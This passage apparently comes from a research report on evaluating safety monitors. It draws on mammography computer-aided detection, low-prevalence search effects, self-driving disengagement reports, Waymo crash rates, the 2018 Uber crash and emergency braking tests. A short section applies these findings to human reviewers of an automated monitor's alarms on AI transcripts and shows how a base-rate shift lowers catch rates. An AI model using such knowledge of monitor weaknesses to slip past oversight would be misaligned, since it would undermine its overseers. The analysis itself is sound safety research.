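Later studies found less harm but still no benefit. In a follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms up to 2006, summarized in NEJM Clinician, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% at centers that adopted computer-aided detection, and sensitivity did not change.

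Lehman and colleagues then compared digital mammograms that radiologists read from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 with the software and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, a difference that chance could explain. Specificity was 91.6% with the software and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience with it did not explain the lack of benefit.

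In this study, 107 radiologists read some mammograms with the software and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this subgroup result and could not rule out that radiologists had used the software more often on difficult cases. They estimated that the United States was spending more than $400 million a year on the software.

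### How the marks affected radiologists

The low base rate explains why finding each additional cancer would lead to so many false recalls in practice, but not why sensitivity failed to rise. The number of marks may be part of the reason. Lehman and colleagues worked out that a 20% improvement in sensitivity, the most optimistic claim for the software, would mean finding about one more cancer per 1,000 women, while the software placed between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on their images. The radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss thousands of others. In the reading study with 19 radiologists, the software made 340 marks and found 16 cancers, or one for every 21 marks, so radiologists had much more reason to take a mark seriously.

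A missing mark can also mislead radiologists. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reading study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion without calcium deposits abnormal if the software had not marked it. A radiologist who takes an unmarked area to be safe will miss some cancers that they would have found without the software. This could explain the lower sensitivity of the 107 radiologists. However, another large reading study, of digital mammograms, found that the marks had no effect on radiologists' interpretations.

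### Radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

Participants in a reading study also know that researchers are testing them and that no patient depends on their answers. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some that they had previously read in the clinic. The researchers compared their answers with the original decisions on whether to recall the women. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic, and they had differed less from one another there. *Imaging Technology and Practice Assessments*, a later article by the same group, reported that the radiologists' laboratory performance was similar whichever rating scale they used, so the choice of scale is unlikely to explain the gap.

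The radiologists may have done better in the clinic because they had more information. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, pointed out that the radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues kept test and clinic conditions as similar as possible for ten expert readers in Australia, who each reread 200 examinations from their own past work. This time sensitivity tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, though not significantly.

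How Soh and colleagues chose the cases may have contributed to this. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed, so clinical sensitivity was about 50% by design. An experienced reader could easily do better on a second reading.

Overall, the readers' test answers agreed fairly well with their clinical decisions when they could see the woman's earlier mammograms. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.77 for another group that read the same images twice under identical conditions. Without the earlier mammograms, it fell to 0.69. The two studies suggest that a reading study can underestimate or overestimate clinical performance, so evaluators cannot apply a standard correction to the results.

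### Missing what is rare

Cancers are also far more common in reading studies than in clinics, which changes how people search. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching images miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Wolfe and colleagues as the first in visual cognition to explore the problem, which radiology researchers had raised earlier. Wolfe described a related experiment in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when only 2% of the bags did.

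The volunteers were not professionals and had little at stake. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) repeated the comparison with expert radiologists in a working clinic. They gradually mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the clinic's normal workload, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer, they missed only 12%, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (2013).

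People can miss very rare kinds of target even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, noted that 0.5% to 1% of mammograms show cancer, but that any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer.

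Researchers disagree about the cause. Willis (2012) found that junior doctors' sensitivity and specificity in reading X-rays can change with the base rate, and thought the most plausible explanation was that doctors adjust their threshold according to the results of previous cases. If so, they miss more when problems are rare but also raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists found that searchers who could correct their last answer caught many of their mistakes, which suggests that they had answered too quickly. In an experiment with 60 members of the public, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most misses to lapses of attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

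The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with bursts of common targets and telling the searchers how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

A shift in base rate can therefore change a human monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate as well as precision. When it does, precision calculated from the new base rate and the old sensitivity and false-positive rate will be wrong.

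The same probably applies to people who review an automated monitor's alarms. For them, the base rate is the monitor's precision, which in the earlier transcript example fell from 99% in a balanced staged test to 1% in deployment. Suppose the reviewers recognized 88% of the true alarms in the test and 70% in deployment, as Evans and colleagues' radiologists did with cancers. The monitor and reviewers together would catch 87% of dangerous transcripts in the test but 69% in deployment, although the monitor flagged 99% in both. The real loss could be larger or smaller, because judging a flagged transcript differs from searching an image. Alert fatigue could add to the loss.

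### A randomized trial in Sweden

First-generation software did better when researchers tested it as a substitute for a second radiologist. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomized trial with 31,057 British women in routine screening. One reader with the software performed about as well as two readers, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). US facilities used the software to assist a single reader. The trial does not show how much that improved on one reader working alone, because its comparison was with two readers.

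The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a modern system in a similar way in Sweden. The software, Transpara from ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score. Lund University explains that the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. The software also marked suspicious findings for them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. An earlier analysis found that the new arrangement reduced readings by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). That implies only about one examination in eight went to two readers.

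*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, including those diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines these results with an earlier finding that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

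| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | about 6.4 | about 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | about 80% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to check that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse than double reading, and it met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* also reported that AI-supported reading reduced later diagnoses by 12%. But the interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. So the evidence that AI-supported reading is no worse is stronger than the evidence that it prevents interval cancers. The increase in sensitivity, however, was statistically significant.

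Interval cancers are especially useful for evaluating a monitor because they reveal what it missed. A reading study can include only cancers that somebody has already found. MASAI followed every woman, including those whom neither the software nor a radiologist had flagged, and most dangerous cancers that screening missed would eventually cause symptoms. Random assignment also removed the main weakness of the US studies, in which facilities or radiologists chose when to use the software.

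The trial's results also reflect how radiologists read mammograms at the natural base rate of cancer. If the risk scores are accurate, they concentrate cancers in the small group of mammograms that two people read and make them even rarer in the large group that one person reads. Evidence about rare targets suggests that single readers might miss a larger share of the cancers in their group. The trial's results include any such misses, but a reading study in which 25% or 50% of the cases were cancers could not have measured that risk.

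It is unclear from these results how much the additional detections helped women. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would probably have been found more than two years after screening, or never. Finding tumors that would never have caused harm raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone. However, Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial* reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types in the AI-supported group. That would be a benefit, but the figure is based on even fewer cases than the overall comparison.

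MASAI also tested one company's product in one country, with experienced radiologists. Its readers falsely recalled about 1.5% of women without cancer, while the US radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study falsely recalled more than 8%. US facilities usually rely on one reader, so the software would add to that radiologist's work instead of replacing part of a second radiologist's. Less experienced readers might also rely more on the software's marks, or find it harder to dismiss false ones.

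## California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars

When a company tests a self-driving car on public roads, a trained safety driver usually sits behind the wheel, watches the road and the car, and takes over if something looks wrong. The driver is a safety monitor, and each takeover is an alarm. In 2014, California began requiring companies to report these takeovers, known as disengagements, to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. The department dropped the requirement in April 2026.

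Legally, a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the driver to take immediate control (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Companies also had to describe the circumstances, such as weather, traffic and nearby construction.

The California DMV wanted to know what each company was testing, where, and in what conditions its cars had problems. It repeated in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, but news outlets used them that way anyway. According to Claims Journal, the reports were the only standardized measure of the technology that the US public could see.

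### What a takeover count measures

Claims Journal gave these results for 2019. The rates per 1,000 miles follow from the mileage.

| Company | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13,219 | 0.076 |
| Cruise | 12,221 | 0.082 |
| Zoox | about 1,700 | about 0.6 |
| Apple | about 118 | about 8.5 |

The gap between Waymo and Cruise means very little. All the companies together drove nearly 2.9 million autonomous miles that year, so these two cannot have had more than about 240 disengagements between them. With so few, chance could easily produce a difference of 8%. The two companies also tested on different roads. Cruise tested only in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburbs such as Mountain View, and safety drivers usually intervene less often outside congested cities.

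Larger gaps are also hard to interpret, because a disengagement count includes both true and false alarms. The count falls if the car improves, but also if the roads are easier, the drivers intervene later, or the company reports fewer of their interventions. Hospitals could check sepsis alerts against what happened to the patients, but once a safety driver has taken over, nobody can observe what the car would have done.

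Waymo used simulation to decide which disengagements to report for 2016, according to Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Its drivers took over many thousands of times a year. Waymo simulated what would have happened if they had not, and reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe. That left 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or 0.2 per 1,000 miles. In nine of those 124 cases, the simulated car hit an obstacle or another road user.

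This is a reasonable way to separate true alarms from false ones if the simulator is accurate, but it means Waymo's figure can't be meaningfully compared with that of a company that counts every takeover. If Waymo's drivers took over 5,000 times that year, counting every takeover would have made its rate 40 times higher. Bosch reported more than 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles, a rate thousands of times Waymo's, but Harris warned readers not to conclude that Waymo's cars were thousands of times safer.

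Publishing the count could also change how safety drivers behaved. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora and had earlier led Google's project, told Claims Journal that measuring companies this way creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel pressure not to intervene. A driver who waits longer before taking over has raised the threshold for an alarm, which reduces needless takeovers but increases the chance of a collision. The company's figures would improve with fewer takeovers even if the driver had stopped watching, as happened before a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

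Waymo also objected, saying the metric gave no relevant insight into its cars' abilities and did not distinguish them from anyone else's. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, called it a "myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of whether a car is ready for commercial service. He suggested reviewing large amounts of raw video instead. Waymo and Cruise had much better figures than Zoox or Apple, so their objections were not just excuses for poor results. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomous vehicles, accepted some of the objections but found others disingenuous, because the companies could have better explained the circumstances of each disengagement.

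### Driving that the reports left out

Companies had to report disengagements only for cars on testing permits. Once a company began commercial service under a deployment permit, its reports no longer included that driving. The table shows the test mileage that companies reported, taken from the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) and *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and from the State Assembly's overview.

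| Twelve months to November | With a safety driver | Driverless | All test miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.8 million | 3.3 million | 9.1 million |
| 2024 | 3.9 million | 0.6 million | 4.5 million |
| 2025 | more than 4.8 million | 4.2 million | more than 9 million |

Test mileage halved in 2024, partly because leading companies were moving from supervised testing to driverless testing and robotaxi services, according to Cities of the Future's *Waymo and Zoox Lead the Way in AV Testing*. The other major cause was Cruise's collapse. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise lost its driverless permits. It had driven 63% of the driverless test miles in 2023, according to Claims Journal (2024), or about 2.1 million miles. Those miles were equal to about three quarters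 of the fall in driverless test mileage the following year.

Waymo's commercial driving grew far larger than all the driving covered by the reports. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cites company figures that add up to about 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. The disengagement reports for roughly the same period covered about 0.6 million driverless miles by all companies combined.

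Total test mileage recovered in 2025, but driverless cars drove nearly half of it. They had no safety driver whose takeovers the company could count, so a disengagement meant that someone had to deactivate the technology to protect the car, its passengers or the public. An overall rate for 2025 would therefore mix two different kinds of event.

The reports also left out tests in simulation, on private roads and in other states. Companies tested in Arizona and Florida partly because those states did not require disclosure.

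### What companies report now

The California DMV explained the change in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, writing that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine interventions. The department described the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode. But Waymo, the state's largest tester, said in 2016 that it had been leaving out thousands of deactivations, so the two evidently disagreed about what counted as a disengagement.

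The new rules replace disengagements with several other measures, and most of them also apply to commercial service.

| What companies report | In testing | In commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers by a test driver after a system failure | Yes | Yes, if there is a test driver |
| Stops in a traffic lane after which a person must drive or retrieve the car | Yes, if driverless | Yes, if driverless |
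| Hard braking | Yes | No |
| Crashes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes |

The department previously learned about stranded cars only from social media and the news. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. Under the new rules, companies must report how long each car was stranded and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

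Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) while slowing at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. Sensors can measure this, so companies have much less discretion than they had over disengagements. But the measurement alone does not distinguish a correct stop for a child running into the road from a mistaken stop for a shadow. The rule also applies only where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more. In Teoh and colleagues' data, nearly half of the driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police were on roads with limits of 25 or less.

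A company must also complete a minimum amount of testing before offering a commercial service. For ordinary cars, the minimum is 50,000 miles at each phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must present a safety case as well, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

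### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car completes its 50,000 miles without a crash. How high could its true crash rate still be? Treat each mile as an independent trial with the same small probability p of failure. The probability of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

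For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A car that has driven 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate as high as 60 per million miles. This limit comes from the same rule of thumb that gave a false-positive rate of up to 0.3% for a monitor with no false alarms on 1,000 transcripts. Human drivers in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver has about an 80% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. The required mileage is enough to reveal a very dangerous car but not to show that a car is as safe as a human driver, so most of the evidence for that has to come from the safety case.

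*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same calculation to deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it would require data on about 96 deaths.

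Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without either could show that a car does no worse than human drivers on those measures. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before a car went on sale could not by itself show that the car was safe with respect to deaths.

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the sample. Millions of collision-free miles in dry Phoenix suburbs put no limit on the failure rate in snow, or after a major software update changes how the car drives. Test miles with a safety driver are even weaker evidence. If the driver prevents every collision, the record shows only how safe the car and driver are together. To apply the bound to the car alone, the company would have to count every takeover that prevented a crash as a failure, and it would need a simulation like Waymo's to identify those takeovers.

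### Crashes in driverless service

In commercial service there is no safety driver to prevent a crash, so researchers can measure outcomes directly, but they still have to decide what counts as a crash. Until 2025, federal rules required self-driving companies to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police.

Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known company's name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%). Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways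 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

The result depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Driverless Waymo cars had 372 incidents in the sample, and counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers judged definitely reportable would give 0.5 per million miles, 88% below the human rate. The researchers cautiously included the "maybe" cases, but all these decisions were subjective, and some incident descriptions contained little detail.

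Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It avoids the problem of trivial contacts by focusing on crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags. The two analyses can be compared on injuries.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cities, Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
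| All cities, Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco, Waymo | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

The overall reductions agree closely, but the human crash rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and made neither adjustment. Both approaches are defensible, and Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers under either.

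Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. The latest, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), compared 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on the companies' crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were almost as large when Waymo's cars were compared with people driving recent models.

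Some of the reduction in injuries is due to empty cars rather than driving skill. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and its own airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost match Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. Self-driving companies reported two deaths to federal regulators between 2021 and mid-2026, according to the State Assembly's overview. Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately. The miles also come from many software versions, in cities with hardly any snow, and the comparison excludes freeways.

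These results cannot be extended to other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a crash rate. Cruise's disengagement rate in 2019 had been almost the same as Waymo's, but nobody outside the company could tell whether its driverless cars were as safe. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the federal data were not good enough for continuous monitoring as these services expand. California's new rules partly fix this by requiring every company to report its crashes and mileage in both testing and service.

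## Emergency braking and the price of false alarms

An emergency braking system is a safety monitor that brakes hard when it predicts a collision, without waiting for the driver. If it misses a danger, someone may die, but if it raises a false alarm, the car stops for no reason and the car behind may hit it. Uber tried to avoid such false alarms in its self-driving test cars, and its precautions contributed to the death of a pedestrian hit by one of the cars in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

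### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. On the evening of March 18, it was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour along a road with street lighting. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a point with no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

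| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Reclassified her as a vehicle, still stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Predicted that this vehicle would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
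| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as a stationary bicycle |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle directly in its path, recognized an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
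| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengaged when the operator took the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman early enough but never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but it discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object. It also assumed unknown objects were stationary. So although she was walking steadily toward the car's lane, the system repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or driving along the next lane.

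Uber's engineers had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Yet the company trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB they saw such pedestrians routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. As with the safety drivers in California, an operator who took over in time would have kept this weakness from causing a crash.

### One second without braking

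Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than about 0.7 g (7 meters per second squared) or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the system waited one second before braking. During that time it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began.

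Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme maneuvers to avoid nonexistent hazards. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, rather than brake hard to lessen the impact.

Police measurements showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it could have stopped from 43 miles per hour in about 68 feet, and it was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the suppression began. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. Even without the one-second delay, Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake would have left it going more than 30 miles per hour at impact.

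If an alarm threshold is set by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of misses, Uber could justify waiting for stronger evidence before braking, because it expected the operator to step in and so a miss seemed less harmful. This arrangement depended on the operator paying attention. NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a maneuver could be reasonable in an experimental system that was bound to make errors, but it concluded that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

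### Two missing safeguards

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements to see what its system would have done. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either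 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car also had a second operator, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and had the operator in the driver's seat do both jobs. This let the company run more test cars, but the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, with nobody else watching.

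### Automation complacency

Records showed that the Tempe operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds and raised her eyes about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

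Automation complacency is a decline in performance when people do not monitor an automated system closely enough. According to research cited by the NTSB, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving a system can make its human monitor less reliable. Similarly, radiologists in the mammography experiments missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

The NTSB concluded that the operator's prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency" and had led her to detect the pedestrian too late. It also found that Uber had not adequately recognized this risk or taken effective measures against it. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors.

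The operator's decision to watch television at work may reflect complacency as well as misconduct. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she was not the only operator to break the rule against using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators doing so, even though it checked the videos from its in-car cameras infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

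Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it removed the suppression and allowed the car to brake hard even if that would only soften an impact. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car had two operators again, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber reported that false alarms had not increased without the suppression. That is encouraging, but its cars were now driving at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, so the result does not show how often they would have braked needlessly at 45 miles per hour in Tempe. Still, Uber had weakened the car's emergency response because of the risks of false alarms, and at least some of that protection could be restored without the expected problems.

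### Rear-end crashes in ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars assists a driver who is already in control. In 2016, 20 manufacturers agreed to make a low-speed version standard on nearly all new US cars by September 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, tested the systems on tracks and published the results for buyers. NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, noted that most crashes and deaths happen at speeds above the 25 miles per hour covered by the manufacturers' agreement.

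Even so, the systems appear to prevent many crashes. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US Department of Transportation, matched vehicles' equipment to police crash reports. In its first study, cars with both emergency braking and collision warning had 49% fewer rear-end crashes, and 53% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, than cars with neither, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

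A larger follow-up used data on 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) by MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the partnership. MITRE (2025) separately reported that rear-end crashes again fell by 49% overall, with the reduction growing from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023.

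These are comparisons between cars with and without the technology, and the cars or their drivers may differ in other ways. WardsAuto reported that researchers had not yet determined whether the systems had activated in the crashes that occurred. But other studies found similar effects. IIHS estimated that emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 50% for vehicles equipped with it, and by 43% for pickup trucks.

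Police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in the United States in 2019. If emergency braking halved that number across all vehicles, it would prevent about a million crashes a year. A monitor developed and checked largely in staged tests can therefore be very useful in open deployment, even if those tests cover only some of the conditions there.

### Pedestrians on unlit roads

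The results for pedestrians were less consistent. In IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), vehicles whose braking systems could detect pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than vehicles without such systems, and 30% fewer with injuries. Streetsblog USA's *Automatic Braking Doesn't Work on Dark Streets* (2022) reports the institute's breakdown of more than 1,500 crashes by lighting.

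| Conditions | Reduction in pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Night, with street lighting | 33% |
| Night, without street lighting | No difference |

The overall reduction of 27% implies that about one in six of the crashes happened on unlit roads at night. But 34% of US pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019 happened in those conditions. If the systems had no effect on unlit roads at night and reduced deaths by a third everywhere else, total deaths would fall by about 22%. The 27% figure therefore probably overstates how much the systems reduce deaths.

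PARTS found a much smaller benefit, a 9% reduction in frontal crashes involving people outside vehicles. That figure covers people on bicycles and scooters and in wheelchairs as well as pedestrians, so it is not directly comparable with the institute's.

Evaluators ran the early track tests in daylight, leaving out the conditions in which a large share of pedestrians die, so the tests could not have revealed the problem. The braking systems had not become worse after they left the track.

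The weakness also appeared on the track once evaluators tested in the dark. In March 2022, IIHS and its sister organization petitioned regulators to require systems that work in the dark (IIHS, *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark*, 2022). IIHS also developed a nighttime test, and performance dropped substantially during its trials (IIHS, *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*). *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) varied the road lighting and the clothing on the mannequin that crossed in front of three cars.

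NHTSA's 2024 rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, also covers darkness, with pedestrian tests in daylight and in near darkness of no more than 0.2 lux. The dark tests use low and high beams separately. The car must brake in time to avoid touching the mannequin.

### Two tests for phantom braking

When a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there, drivers call it phantom braking. Unless phantom braking causes a crash or the driver complains, it usually leaves no public record, and many drivers probably don't complain. This makes it much harder to estimate how often emergency braking activates needlessly than how many crashes it prevents.

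Standard 127 tests for needless braking in two staged scenarios. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews use to cover trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration to what manual braking would produce.

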